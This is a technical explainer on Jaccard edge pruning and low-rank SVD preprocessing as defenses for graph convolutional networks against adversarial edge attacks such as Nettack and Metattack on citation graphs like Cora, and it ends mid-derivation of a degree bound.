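# Jaccard edge pruning and low-rank SVD preprocessing as defenses for graph neural networks

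## Classifying papers in a citation graph, and attacks that change its edges

GCN-Jaccard and GCN-SVD are methods for protecting a graph neural network when someone has tampered with its graph. A graph neural network classifies the items in a network partly by the items they link to, so false links can mislead it. Both methods clean the graph before training. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, proposed GCN-Jaccard, which deletes edges between nodes whose features have too little in common. Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues (2020), in *All You Need Is Low (Rank)*, proposed GCN-SVD. It splits the graph's adjacency matrix (the table of zeros and ones recording which nodes share an edge) into a sum of simple patterns ordered by size, keeps the few largest and discards the rest. Both groups found their filter by inspecting graphs altered by existing attacks,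 especially one named Nettack, and both reported that it recovered much of the lost accuracy. Wu and colleagues also called their defense "attack-independent". Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) disputed this in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, arguing that when a filter is built around the edges one attack chooses, other attackers can choose different edges.

### The task and the network

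The usual test problem is to classify scientific papers by topic in a graph where each paper is a node and each citation is an edge. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) treats these edges as undirected. Each paper also has a bag-of-words vector, with one entry per word in a fixed dictionary. In Cora, the best-known of these collections, an entry is 1 if the word occurs in the paper and 0 if it does not. Cora has 2,708 machine-learning papers, a dictionary of 1,433 words and seven topics, including neural networks, reinforcement learning and theory. The network trains on the topics of a few papers and predicts the rest. Kipf and Welling used 20 labelled papers per topic, or 140 for Cora. The words and citations of the unlabelled papers are also in the graph during training.

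A graph convolutional network (GCN) does this by repeatedly averaging a node's features with those of its neighbours. Kipf and Welling's two-layer version is

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat A\;\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat A X W^{(0)}\right) W^{(1)}\right), \qquad \hat A = \tilde D^{-1/2}(A+I)\,\tilde D^{-1/2}.$$

Here $A$ is the adjacency matrix, and each row of $X$ is one paper's word vector. Adding the identity matrix $I$ gives every node an edge to itself (a self-loop), so that the average includes the paper's own words. $\tilde D$ is a diagonal matrix of the nodes' degrees, or numbers of edges, including self-loops. Multiplying by $\tilde D^{-1/2}$ on both sides normalises the sum by giving the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ the weight $1/\sqrt{(d_i+1)(d_j+1)}$, where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are their degrees without self-loops.

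The innermost product, $\hat A X$, replaces each paper's word vector with a weighted sum of its own and its neighbours' vectors. The trained matrix $W^{(0)}$ turns that sum into a set of intermediate features, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. The features are then summed over neighbours in the same way, $W^{(1)}$ produces one score per topic, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only the two $W$ matrices, to fit the labelled papers. Because the neighbour sum is applied twice, a prediction depends on papers up to two citations away.

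Averaging helps because papers mostly cite papers on their own topic. This tendency is called homophily, and Mujkanovic and colleagues measure it as the fraction of edges that join nodes of the same class, which is 0.80 in the version of Cora they use and 0.74 in CiteSeer, a similar collection. But the GCN includes every edge in $A$ in the sum without checking whether it is plausible, and weights it only by node degrees.

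One false edge can change how a paper is classified. Suppose each paper's words are reduced to a score of +1 if they point to neural networks, −1 if they point to theory, and 0 if they point to neither. The target paper scores 0 and has three neighbours, two at +1 and one at −1, each of which also has three edges. With self-loops, every term gets the weight $1/\sqrt{4\cdot 4}=0.25$, and the weighted sum is 0.25, so the target is classified as a neural-networks paper. An attacker then links it to a theory paper that had only one edge before. The weight of each genuine neighbour drops to $1/\sqrt{5\cdot 4}\approx 0.224$, while the new neighbour gets a larger weight, $1/\sqrt{5\cdot 3}\approx 0.258$, because it has fewer edges. The sum is now about −0.03, so the target is classified as a theory paper.

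If all three neighbours had agreed, the attacker would have needed three such edges. For a paper with 30 neighbours in the same two-to-one split, a single edge would only lower the sum from 0.90 to 0.78. These numbers are only illustrative, because a real GCN averages twice and learns its weights, but low-degree nodes are vulnerable there too.

### What the attacker may do

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker may change, how much, and what the attacker knows. In most of the work on these two defenses the attacker changes edges, within a budget $\Delta$, the largest number of edges the attacker may add or remove. Mujkanovic and colleagues write this as $\|\tilde A - A\|_0 \le 2\Delta$, where $\tilde A$ is the altered matrix and the left-hand side counts the entries that differ. (The 2 is there because one undirected edge fills two entries.)

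In a local attack, the attacker tries to get one chosen node misclassified, with a budget that usually grows with that node's degree. In a global attack, the attacker tries to lower accuracy over the whole test set, with a budget set as a percentage of the graph's edges.

Attacks also differ in whether the edges change before or after training. In an evasion attack, the model trains on the clean graph, and the attacker then changes the edges while the weights stay fixed. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the edges first and the model trains on the altered graph. Poisoning is harder to compute because the attacker has to find the changes that do the most damage to a model trained on the altered graph. It is also the more natural setting for citation graphs, where the papers to be classified are already present during training.

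Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In the most commonly used attacks, the attacker knows the graph, the words in each paper and the training labels, but has no access to the model. The attacker therefore attacks an undefended surrogate model and hopes that the damage carries over to the real one. In a non-adaptive attack, the attacker computes the attack without considering the defense, usually on a surrogate, and then applies it to the defended model. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defense and designs the attack to get around it.

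### Nettack

Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, introduced Nettack, a local attack that can change both edges and words. It starts by training a surrogate, which is a GCN with the ReLU taken out. The two weight matrices then merge into one matrix $W$, and the class scores become simply $S = \hat A^2 X W$, with one row per paper and one column per class. For a target paper $t$ whose class is $y$, the attack tries to maximise

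$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max_{c \ne y} S_{tc} - S_{ty},$$

which is the lead of the strongest wrong class over the right one. Once this is positive, the surrogate misclassifies the target.

The search is greedy and never undoes an earlier choice. At each step the algorithm computes what $\mathcal{L}_s$ would be after each allowed edge flip (adding a missing edge or deleting an existing one) and each allowed feature flip (adding a word to a paper or removing one). It makes the single best change and repeats from the altered graph until the budget runs out. Recomputing $\hat A^2$ for every candidate would be very slow, so Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates each affected entry in constant time. They preferred exact scores to gradients because an edge is either there or not, and the gradient at 0 often mispredicts the effect of a jump to 1, in some of their plots even getting the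 sign wrong. When the search ends, a new GCN is trained on the altered graph, and the attack succeeds if this GCN misclassifies the target.

Nettack's default budget is the target's degree plus 2. Zügner and colleagues based it on degree because the predicted class of a well-connected node is harder to change. For a paper with three citations, the budget is therefore five changes, more than the example above needed even against three agreeing neighbours. In a direct attack, the algorithm changes the target's own edges and words. In an influencer attack, it can change only the edges and words of other nodes, which in the experiments were five of the target's neighbours.

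Nettack limits its candidate changes with two constraints meant to keep them unnoticeable. The constraint on edges limits how much the degree distribution can change, meaning how many nodes have one edge, two edges and so on. In real networks this distribution often follows a power law, with many nodes having few edges and a few having very many. Nettack fits one power law to the clean and altered graphs together and one to each separately, then compares the fits with a likelihood-ratio statistic. It allows a change only if the statistic stays below about 0.004, which is very strict, since two samples drawn from the same power law would exceed this value 95 percent of the time.

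Nettack may always remove a word from a paper, but it may add one only if that word already co-occurs, elsewhere in the collection, with enough of the paper's own words. To test a new word, Nettack computes the probability that a walker starting at a random word of the paper reaches it in one step, where each step leads to a word that has appeared alongside the current one. The new word passes if this probability is at least half of the highest achievable. For neural-networks papers, the constrained attack favoured words like "probabilistic" and "bayesian", while the unconstrained one used "david".

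Neither constraint did much to stop the attack. Zügner and colleagues picked 40 target papers per run from those the surrogate classified correctly: the ten with the largest classification margin, the ten with the smallest, and 20 at random. The classification margin is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class, so a negative margin means an error. On the Cora-ML graph, a GCN trained on clean data classified 90 percent of the targets correctly, but only 1 percent after a direct Nettack attack. Adding random edges to papers of other classes left 61 percent correct, so the choice of edges matters a great deal. The influencer version of the attack left 67 percent correct. Almost all low-degree targets were misclassified after the direct attack. Even among nodes with more than 100 edges, where the budget is also over 100 changes, only 5 percent were still classified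 correctly. Most of the damage came from edge changes, and word changes added a little.

### Other attacks

Tests of the two defenses often use three other kinds of attack. FGSM-type attacks, named after the fast gradient sign method for images, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the entries of the adjacency matrix and flip the entries expected to do the most damage. PGD (projected gradient descent), which *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (2019) adapted to edge changes, gives every possible flip a value between 0 and 1, adjusts all the values together in repeated gradient steps within the budget, and then samples the actual flips from them. Metattack, introduced in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019), is a global poisoning attack that differentiates through the surrogate's whole training run to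 find the edge whose flip would most harm the trained model, flips it and repeats. By changing 5 percent of the edges of Cora-ML, it raised a GCN's error rate from 16.6 to 24.5 percent.

Nettack and Metattack remain standard choices; *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks* (2025) uses both.

### The graphs, and their confusing names

Almost all the evidence comes from five graphs. In the table, the full graph sizes come from Kipf and Welling for Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, and from Entezari and colleagues for the other two. Many experiments use only a graph's largest connected component, the largest set of nodes in which a path connects every pair. Cora has 78 connected components, according to *Graph Neural Networks Exponentially Lose Expressive Power for Node Classification* (2019). The component sizes come from *Elastic Graph Neural Networks* (2021), except Cora-ML's,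 which come from Entezari and colleagues.

| Graph | Nodes | Classes | Words | Full graph (nodes / edges) | Largest component (nodes / edges) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | machine-learning papers | 7 | 1,433 | 2,708 / 5,429 | 2,485 / 5,069 |
| Cora-ML | machine-learning papers | 7 | 2,879 | 2,995 / 8,416 | 2,810 / 7,981 |
| CiteSeer | scientific papers | 6 | 3,703 | 3,327 / 4,732 | 2,110 / 3,668 |
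| PubMed | papers on diabetes | 3 | 500 | 19,717 / 44,338 | 19,717 / 44,338 |
| PolBlogs | liberal and conservative blogs | 2 | none | 1,490 / 19,025 | 1,222 / 16,714 |

*Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* (2020) points out that GCN-Jaccard has nothing to compare on PolBlogs, because that graph has no node features. Edge counts for the same graph vary slightly between papers. For example, Cora has 5,278 edges in some papers and 5,429 in others.

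Three groups use the name Cora-ML for different graphs. Wu and colleagues report results on "CORA-ML", but they describe a graph with 2,708 nodes, 5,429 edges and 1,433 words, which is plain Cora. Entezari and colleagues use the 2,810-node component of the real Cora-ML, the same size as the graph in the Nettack paper. Mujkanovic and colleagues also write "Cora ML" and took their graph from Nettack's published code, but it has 2,485 nodes and 1,433 words, which matches the largest component of plain Cora. A 5 percent budget is about 250 edges on that graph and about 400 on the 2,810-node one. The vocabularies also differ, which matters for Jaccard pruning because it compares words. Accuracies on "Cora-ML" from these three groups are therefore not directly comparable, and a gap of a few points between them may not reflect any difference between the defenses.

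### Attack artifacts and threat models

If the edges that Nettack adds across many graphs all share a property, there are two possible reasons. The threat model may force that property on every attacker. For example, an attacker with a budget of five edges cannot make six changes, so a defense that withstood every set of five changes would hold against every attacker with that budget, including unknown ones. Or the property may be an attack artifact, a regularity in one algorithm's changes that the threat model does not force on other attackers. It could come from the greedy search, from the linear surrogate, or from the algorithm having no reason to avoid it. A filter that relies on an artifact can score very well against that algorithm and still offer little protection against an attacker who picks other edges from the same permitted set. Mujkanovic and colleagues describe this pitfall.

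An attacker doesn't have to link papers on different topics, but a GCN averages neighbours, so pulling a paper toward the wrong topic generally requires neighbours from that topic. In Zügner and Günnemann's analysis of Metattack on Cora-ML, 71 percent of all changes were new edges between papers of different classes. Avoiding such edges altogether would presumably make an attack much less effective. Avoiding only edges between papers that share no words is a much weaker constraint, because papers on different topics can still have vocabulary in common. A defense's value depends on how much damage an attacker must give up to get past its filter, which can't be determined by inspecting the output of an attack that wasn't designed to evade it.

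Researchers also disagree about whether the threat model should include Nettack's degree-distribution constraint. Entezari and colleagues rely on it for part of their case, arguing that an attack that respects it will show up in the small singular values their filter discards. Mujkanovic and colleagues drop the constraint and limit only the number of changed edges. They argue that the degree distribution is just one of many properties by which two graphs could differ and has no clear connection to any particular node's class. They also cite Zügner and Günnemann, who found that enforcing the constraint barely weakened their own attack.

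## Inspection of attacked graphs and the Jaccard edge filter

Wu and colleagues based GCN-Jaccard on an inspection of four attacks on citation graphs, including Nettack, an FGSM-type attack and JSMA (Jacobian-based saliency map approach). FGSM and JSMA both come from research on images, but JSMA follows the gradient of the network's output scores instead of the loss.

The other, IG-JSMA, was their own refinement of JSMA. Like Zügner and colleagues, they considered the gradient at 0 a poor guide to the effect of adding an edge. Their example is ReLU, which rises by 1 between 0 and 1 although its computed gradient at 0 is 0. IG-JSMA averages the gradient over a series of points between 0 and 1, which better estimates the effect of the whole change.

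### What the attacks had in common

In all four attacks, changing edges did more damage than changing words. Attacks that changed only words generally failed to change the target's predicted class. The attacks tended to add edges rather than remove them, and to join the target to papers with different words and a different topic.

Wu and colleagues attribute this to the averaging in a GCN. Adding an edge includes the new neighbour's whole word vector in the target's average, which can shift every entry. Changing one word shifts a single entry, and if the target has many neighbours, their words can easily outweigh the change.

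They compared papers' words using Jaccard similarity, the number of words both papers have divided by the number at least one has. They trained a two-layer GCN on Cora and selected the papers it classified correctly with a probability of at least 0.8. They then plotted histograms of the similarity between these papers and their neighbours before and after the FGSM attack. The attack greatly increased the number of neighbours with low similarity.

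The case study used Nettack to attack node 200, a paper with three citations. Nettack could change both words and edges, but it changed no words. It removed the edge to paper 1582, which had a similarity of 0.113 to node 200, and added edges to papers 1762 and 350, which share no words with node 200.

Like Nettack, the global attack Metattack tends to connect nodes with large feature differences. *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* finds this by comparing the feature differences across the edges of a graph that Metattack had altered.

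Papers 200 and 1582, which Wu and colleagues call similar, have a Jaccard score of 0.113, meaning they share only about one in nine of the words that appear in either paper. If that is typical of a genuine citation, real edges score only a little higher than false ones, which makes it hard to choose a filter threshold that separates them.

### Letting the network learn the edge weights

The first defense that Wu and colleagues tried made the edge weights trainable, without deleting any edges. In an ordinary GCN the edge weights depend only on node degrees, so a model trained on an attacked graph has to average over whatever edges the attacker left there. They reasoned that with trainable weights, the graph might come to differ from the one the attacker had designed.

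They tested the idea on a single paper in Cora, one that the GCN classified correctly with the highest score for its true class. After a Nettack attack, an ordinary GCN misclassified it with a confidence of 0.998. They then made the edge weights trainable, starting from their values in the attacked graph, and left the loss function and everything else unchanged. The retrained network classified the paper correctly with a confidence of 0.912.

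The loss has no term that penalises suspicious edges, so it isn't obvious why this should work. Training can lower an edge's weight only if that edge affects the prediction for some labelled paper. In a two-layer GCN, at least one end of such an edge must be a labelled paper or a neighbour of one. Presumably the false edges made some nearby labelled papers harder to fit, so training lowered the weights of those edges.

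Wu and colleagues suspected that the network had weakened edges between dissimilar papers in particular. To check, they plotted the learned weight of each of the target's edges next to the Jaccard similarity of the two papers it connected. In the clean graph, the target shared at least one word with every neighbour, so every edge with similarity 0 came from the attack. The network had learned low weights for most of the low-similarity edges.

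This is thin evidence, because it comes from a single paper, the one with the highest score before the attack. Its genuine neighbours probably indicated the right topic strongly, which would make it easier to recover than a borderline paper. Wu and colleagues used the experiment mainly as a step towards a simpler defence. Trainable weights add a parameter for every edge, which could make the model slower and less accurate. If training mostly weakens edges between dissimilar papers, deleting those edges beforehand might work about as well. Wu and colleagues also argued that normal papers seldom link to many papers they have nothing in common with.

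### The filter

For two nodes $u$ and $v$ with binary features, let $M_{11}$ be the number of features that both have, $M_{10}$ the number that only $u$ has, and $M_{01}$ the number that only $v$ has. The Jaccard similarity is

$$J_{u,v} = \frac{M_{11}}{M_{10}+M_{01}+M_{11}}.$$

The formula leaves out features that neither node has. This matters for word vectors because a paper contains only a small part of the dictionary, so almost any two papers would look alike if words missing from both counted as agreement.

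Suppose the dictionary has eight words. Papers A and B are about neural networks, and papers C and D are about theory.

| Paper | neural | network | training | layer | bound | proof | sample | result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A and B share "neural" and "training", so $M_{11}=2$. Only A has "network" and "sample", and only B has "layer" and "result", so $M_{10}=M_{01}=2$ and the similarity is $2/6\approx 0.33$. A and C share no words and score 0. A and D share only "sample" and score $1/6\approx 0.17$.

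GCN-Jaccard then works as follows:

1. Compute $J_{u,v}$ for every edge in the graph.
2. Delete every edge whose score is at or below a threshold, which is 0 in the experiments of Wu and colleagues.
3. Train an ordinary GCN on the graph that remains.

If paper A had edges to B, C and D, the filter would delete only the edge to C. For node 200 it would delete both edges that Nettack added. If a node loses all its edges, the GCN still uses its self-loop to classify it from its own words alone. Against an evasion attack, the filter has to run again on the altered graph before the network makes its predictions.

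Clean graphs also contain some edges with a similarity of 0, and the filter deletes those too. Wu and colleagues found that this did little harm and sometimes helped. They argue that this is because averaging in very different neighbours tends to blur a node's own features. They contrast the filter with an earlier defense that dropped some edges during training regardless of their usefulness and made attacks only slightly less successful. In their view, that method helped only when the dropped edges happened to join dissimilar nodes.

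The filter takes little compute. It checks each existing edge once, so its running time grows linearly with the number of edges. Cora has 5,429 edges but about 3.7 million pairs of papers, and the filter skips the unlinked pairs. The scores don't depend on one another, so they are easy to compute in parallel on a large graph.

### Choosing the threshold

A threshold of 0 deletes only edges between papers that share no words, and published code and later experiments often use a higher one. *Introduction to Graph Defense with Examples*, from the documentation of the widely used attack and defense library DeepRobust, sets GCN-Jaccard's threshold to 0.03 in its sample code for an attacked copy of Cora. GreatX, another open-source library, has a default threshold of 0 and deletes edges with scores at or below it. By default, it also keeps an edge if the node it leads into has no other edge. Code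 that deletes only edges with scores strictly below the threshold must use a small positive value, since it would remove nothing at 0.

Small differences between these thresholds can produce quite different rules. For two papers with 18 words each, one shared word gives a similarity of $1/35\approx 0.029$, two give 0.059, three give 0.091 and four give 0.125. Thresholds of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 all delete only the edges between such papers that have no words in common. At 0.03 the two papers need two shared words to keep their edge, and at 0.1 they need four. The genuine edge between papers 200 and 1582, with a similarity of 0.113, would only just survive a threshold of 0.1.

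In a GitHub thread, a user reported getting 75 percent accuracy from GCN-Jaccard on PubMed after a 25 percent Metattack, instead of the expected 83 percent. The reply suggested trying thresholds of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.1, because the threshold "is important to its performance". *A Robust graph attention network with dynamic adjusted Graph* (2020) uses the same six values for different amounts of tampering. A real defender wouldn't know how many edges an attacker had changed, and would have to choose a threshold another way, such as by accuracy on labelled papers held out from training.

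A high threshold is harder for an attacker to get past because each false edge must connect papers that share more words. But it also deletes more genuine citations, and since the defender can't tell which edges are false, no single threshold is right for every graph.

### Other kinds of features

Jaccard similarity assumes that each feature is either present or absent. Wu and colleagues regard the filter as generic and suggest other similarity measures for numeric features. The usual replacement is cosine similarity,

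$$\cos(x_u,x_v)=\frac{x_u\cdot x_v}{\|x_u\|\,\|x_v\|},$$

where $x_u$ and $x_v$ are the two feature vectors. Fang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *GANI*, a paper on attacks that add fake nodes to a graph, made this change when they tested GCN-Jaccard on PubMed and Cora-ML. Their Cora-ML is the real one, not the plain Cora that Wu and colleagues call CORA-ML, and its features are not binary.

A threshold chosen for one measure doesn't carry over to the other. Papers A and B above have a Jaccard similarity of 0.33 but a cosine similarity of 0.5. When the features are word weights that are never negative, a cosine of 0 means that two papers share no words, so a threshold of 0 deletes the same edges as it does with Jaccard similarity. When features can be negative, a cosine of 0 means only that the two vectors are at right angles, so a threshold of 0 no longer has a natural meaning.

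Some later defenses use the same observation instead of relying on a single round of edge deletions before training. GNNGuard, for example, compares node features while the network is running. By default, GreatX's version keeps an edge only if the cosine similarity between its endpoints' features is at least 0.1.

Pro-GNN, the method that *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* introduces, learns a new adjacency matrix $S$ together with the network. Each entry of $S$ lies between 0 and 1, and the objective includes the penalty

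$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}\left\|\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}-\frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right\|^2,$$

where $d_i$ is the degree of node $i$ in the learned graph. Keeping a strong edge between dissimilar nodes is therefore costly but still possible, if the edge helps enough with the classification. This is close to the trainable weights that Wu and colleagues tried first, with the preference for similar neighbours written into the objective. The paper's argument against cleaning the graph in a separate step is that the cleaned graph may not be the best one for the network that then trains on it.

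### Missing features and deleted edges

PolBlogs has no node features for the filter to compare. To train a GCN on it, Wu and colleagues used an identity matrix as $X$, which gives each blog a feature that no other blog has. Every edge therefore has a Jaccard similarity of 0, and the filter would remove them all. Wu and colleagues tested the defense only on their two citation graphs.

The filter also can't restore an edge that an attacker has removed, because it scores only existing edges. After Nettack's changes to node 200, it would delete the two false edges, but the node would still be missing the citation of paper 1582, one of its three original neighbours. Extending the filter to absent edges would mean scoring millions of pairs, and a high score wouldn't show that an edge had ever existed, because many papers on the same topic don't cite each other. This limitation matters fairly little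 for the attacks that Wu and colleagues examined, which mostly add edges. An attacker who expected the filter could use more of the budget on deletions, though this would probably do less damage per change.

### Why the attacks picked dissimilar neighbours

The four attacks made similar edge changes, but this is weaker evidence than it would be if the attacks were unrelated. They all choose the changes with the largest estimated effect on a GCN or a linear version of one. Metattack works in much the same way. None of these attacks penalizes dissimilar neighbours, because the models they use to compute their changes have no filter.

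Low similarity can be a side effect of choosing edges with Nettack's surrogate. Its class scores are $S=\hat A^2XW$, so the pull of a new neighbour depends on its words, the learned weight of each word for each class, the node degrees, and the words of papers one step further away. The formula has no term for overlap with the target's words. To push a neural-networks paper towards theory, the best neighbour has many words typical of theory and few typical of neural networks. Such a paper often shares no words with the target, but it can share some. In the example above, C and D contain the same two theory words. If "sample" and "result" are weak indicators of topic, C and D pull paper A towards theory about equally strongly, but the filter deletes an edge to C and keeps an edge to D.

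The attacks' constraints also allow a neighbour like D. Nettack's constraints on the degree distribution and on word co-occurrence don't compare the words at the two ends of a new edge. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives an even looser general constraint, which limits only how many entries of the adjacency and feature matrices may change. Under that constraint, an attacker could also add to the target one word that all the intended new neighbours contain. This would get every false edge past a threshold of 0 with a single change to the features.

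How much less damage an attacker does by avoiding the filter depends on how many suitable papers like D the graph contains. At a threshold of 0, the two papers need to share only one word, and the attacker can choose from hundreds of papers on other topics, so the reduction may well be small. Mujkanovic and colleagues later tested attackers who know about the filter and choose their edges accordingly. The inspection by Wu and colleagues showed only that several attack algorithms tend to connect targets to dissimilar neighbours when no filter removes such edges.

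## The spectral argument for a low-rank filter

GCN-SVD rebuilds the adjacency matrix from its largest singular values and their vectors, so edges that don't fit the graph's main patterns lose most of their weight. It doesn't use node features, so it also works on PolBlogs, where Jaccard pruning would delete every edge. Entezari and colleagues expected it to remove Nettack's edges based on a comparison of singular values before and after attacks and a derivation that relates the size of an attack to the degree of its target.

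### Singular values and rank

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of simpler matrices:

$$A = U\Sigma V^\top = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0.$$

For an adjacency matrix $A$, each $u_i$ and $v_i$ is a vector of length 1 with one entry per node. The product $u_i v_i^\top$ is a matrix the same size as $A$ whose rows are all multiples of $v_i^\top$, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ is its weight in the sum. The rank of $A$ is the number of nonzero singular values, which is the number of these matrices needed to rebuild $A$ exactly.

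If a paper H has 25 neighbours that have no other edges, the adjacency matrix of this star has only two distinct rows among its 26. H's row has 25 ones, and the neighbours all share a row with a single 1 in H's column. The matrix therefore has rank 2.

Suppose the star's hub H has $d$ neighbours, and let $x$ be the vector with $\sqrt d$ at H and 1 at each neighbour. Multiplying by $A$ replaces each node's entry with the sum of its neighbours' entries, so H gets $d$ and each neighbour gets $\sqrt d$, which is $\sqrt d$ times $x$. If the entry at H is $-\sqrt d$ instead, multiplying by $A$ scales the vector by $-\sqrt d$. These are the star's only nonzero eigenvalues. The singular values of a symmetric matrix are the absolute values of its eigenvalues, so the star with 25 neighbours has two nonzero singular values, both equal to 5.

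Mujkanovic and colleagues mistakenly remark in an appendix that the adjacency matrix is positive semi-definite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues. Its diagonal is all zeros, so its eigenvalues add up to zero, and any graph with at least one edge has a negative one. The mistake does little harm to their analysis, which depends on the vectors and not on the signs of the eigenvalues, but the negative eigenvalues matter to the filter. If truncation kept only the pattern with eigenvalue 5, it would give each of H's edges a weight of 0.5, link every pair of H's neighbours with a weight of 0.1 and link H to itself with a weight of 2.5. The pattern with eigenvalue −5 cancels these errors.

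The rank-$r$ approximation, or truncated SVD, keeps only the first $r$ terms of the sum:

$$A_r = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top.$$

According to the Eckart-Young-Mirsky theorem, no matrix of rank $r$ or less is closer to $A$ than $A_r$, where distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences between entries. The squared distance from $A$ to $A_r$ is the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values.

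The squared singular values of an adjacency matrix add up to its number of ones, which is twice the number of edges. A pattern with a large singular value therefore accounts for many edges. The two patterns of H's star cover 50 entries. A separate paper with two neighbours also needs two patterns, each with singular value $\sqrt 2$, but they cover only 4. If only one of the two stars can stay, keeping H's gives the better approximation. Dense groups of papers also produce large singular values, with fewer edges than a star needs. Ten papers that all link to one another have 45 edges and a leading singular value of 9, while a star needs 81 edges to reach 9.

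The theorem guarantees only that $A_r$ is the best rank-$r$ approximation to the input matrix. A defender's input is the attacked adjacency matrix, and its best approximation need not be close to the clean matrix.

### What Nettack did to the singular values

Entezari and colleagues expected Nettack's changes to show up in the small singular values because the attack alters the edges of only a few nodes, while the large singular values reflect the structure of the whole graph. They drew on a defense for image classifiers that uses JPEG compression. Attacks on images tend to alter fine detail that people don't notice, and compression removes much of that detail.

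To check, they plotted the singular values of an adjacency matrix before and after one attack on one target. The largest values nearly coincided, and the differences were mainly among the small ones. They saw the same pattern in other attacks and also examined the feature matrices. They therefore call Nettack a "high-rank" attack, meaning that it affects singular values far down the ordered list. The name is a little confusing because a direct attack changes only the target's row and column, so the matrix of changes has rank 2.

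Metattack produces the same pattern as Nettack. *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* reports that it enlarges the singular values and quickly raises the rank of the matrix. Removing Metattack's edges from the attacked graph lowered the rank faster than removing genuine edges did. The paper's explanation is that real networks consist of communities whose members have similar neighbours, while attacks tend to link nodes in different communities. This is a better reason for a low-rank filter than the small footprint of an attack, because it gives some reason to expect the filter to keep genuine edges and remove false ones. Rank is a crude measure of the difference, though, because it counts every nonzero singular value equally, however small.

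Entezari and colleagues' plot of singular values is weaker evidence than it looks because it uses a semi-logarithmic scale. If the singular values are on the logarithmic axis, as is usual, a shift of 0.1 is conspicuous at a singular value of 0.1 but almost invisible at 10.

Weyl's inequality also limits how far the large singular values can move. Adding a matrix $\delta A$ to $A$ changes each singular value by at most the largest singular value of $\delta A$. For any attack that flips five edges at one node, that limit is $\sqrt 5 \approx 2.24$, so this part of the observation follows from the threat model rather than from a particular attack. But the filter also depends on the singular vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$, which determine which nodes each pattern connects, and the inequality doesn't limit how far those can turn.

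### The filter and its later versions

The procedure in the original paper is short:

1. Compute the SVD of the adjacency matrix and keep the $r$ largest singular values with their vectors.
2. Do the same for the feature matrix.
3. Train a GCN on the two rebuilt matrices.

Entezari and colleagues call the result a "vaccinated" GCN. They tried ranks of 5, 10, 15 and 50 and chose 10 for all three of their graphs.

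Truncation returns a matrix of decimal numbers in which almost every pair of nodes can have some weight, including pairs that never had an edge, whereas Jaccard pruning makes a yes-or-no decision about each edge. Some of these weights are negative and some are above 1, and the GCN treats them as edge weights. Mujkanovic and colleagues specify that truncation comes before the self-loops and the degree normalisation.

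Later code often leaves out the second step. *DeepRobust* (2020), which introduced the library of the same name, describes GCN-SVD as a truncation of the adjacency matrix alone. GRB, the code of the Graph Robustness Benchmark, also truncates only the adjacency matrix and leaves the features unchanged, with a default rank of 50. GreatX does the same, with the same default rank, but then sets every rebuilt entry at or below 0.01 to zero, which removes the negative weights and many of the weak links. An option, off by default, sets the remaining entries to one.

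There is little evidence that the feature step helps. Mujkanovic and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that GCN-SVD did little better than an undefended GCN against attacks that changed only features, even though those attacks were not adapted to the defense. They also point out that Entezari and colleagues tested only mixed attacks, in which Nettack strongly favours edge changes.

The change of rank from 10 to 50 matters more. A higher rank keeps more of the clean graph, but also more of whatever an attacker has added. Deng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *GARNET*, think that even 50 is too low. Their defense builds a new graph from the leading singular components instead of using the truncated matrix directly. They put the rank of a rank-50 approximation two orders of magnitude below that of the clean Cora graph. The clean graph's rank is at most 2,708, its number of nodes, so the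 ratio can't be more than about 54. The loss is still large, and they found that clean accuracy improved as the rank rose.

Pro-GNN adds the sum of the singular values to its training objective as a penalty, rather than cutting the list off at a fixed position. It repeatedly subtracts a small constant from every singular value and sets any that become negative to zero. Strong patterns shrink a little each time and weak ones vanish, but the network's training can counteract the shrinkage if a pattern is useful.

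### The degree bound

The theoretical case for GCN-SVD estimates how large an attack on one node can be. Let $A$ be the clean adjacency matrix, $A'$ the attacked one, and $\delta A = A' - A$ the changes. In a direct attack, every edge flip involves the target, so the nonzero entries of $\delta A$ form a star with the target at its centre. An added edge appears as 1 and a deleted edge as −1, but the signs don't affect the singular values. With $n$ flips, the leading singular value is therefore

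$$\sigma_1(\delta A) = \sqrt n.$$

Entezari and colleagues take this from *Spotting Suspicious Link Behavior with fBox* (Shah, Beutel and colleagues, 2014), a paper on detecting fake followers and reviews. Shah and colleagues considered $s$ fake accounts that all link to the same $c$ customers. These links form a full block of ones, with a leading singular value of $\sqrt{cs}$. A star is the case $s=1$ and $c=n$.

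If Nettack spends its whole default budget of $d+2$ changes on the edges of a target with degree $d$, this value is $\sqrt{d+2}$. Entezari and colleagues then reason that the rank-$r$ approximation discards every singular value below $\sigma_r$, so it will remove the attack if

$$\sigma_r > \sqrt{d+2}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad d < \sigma_r^2 - 2.$$

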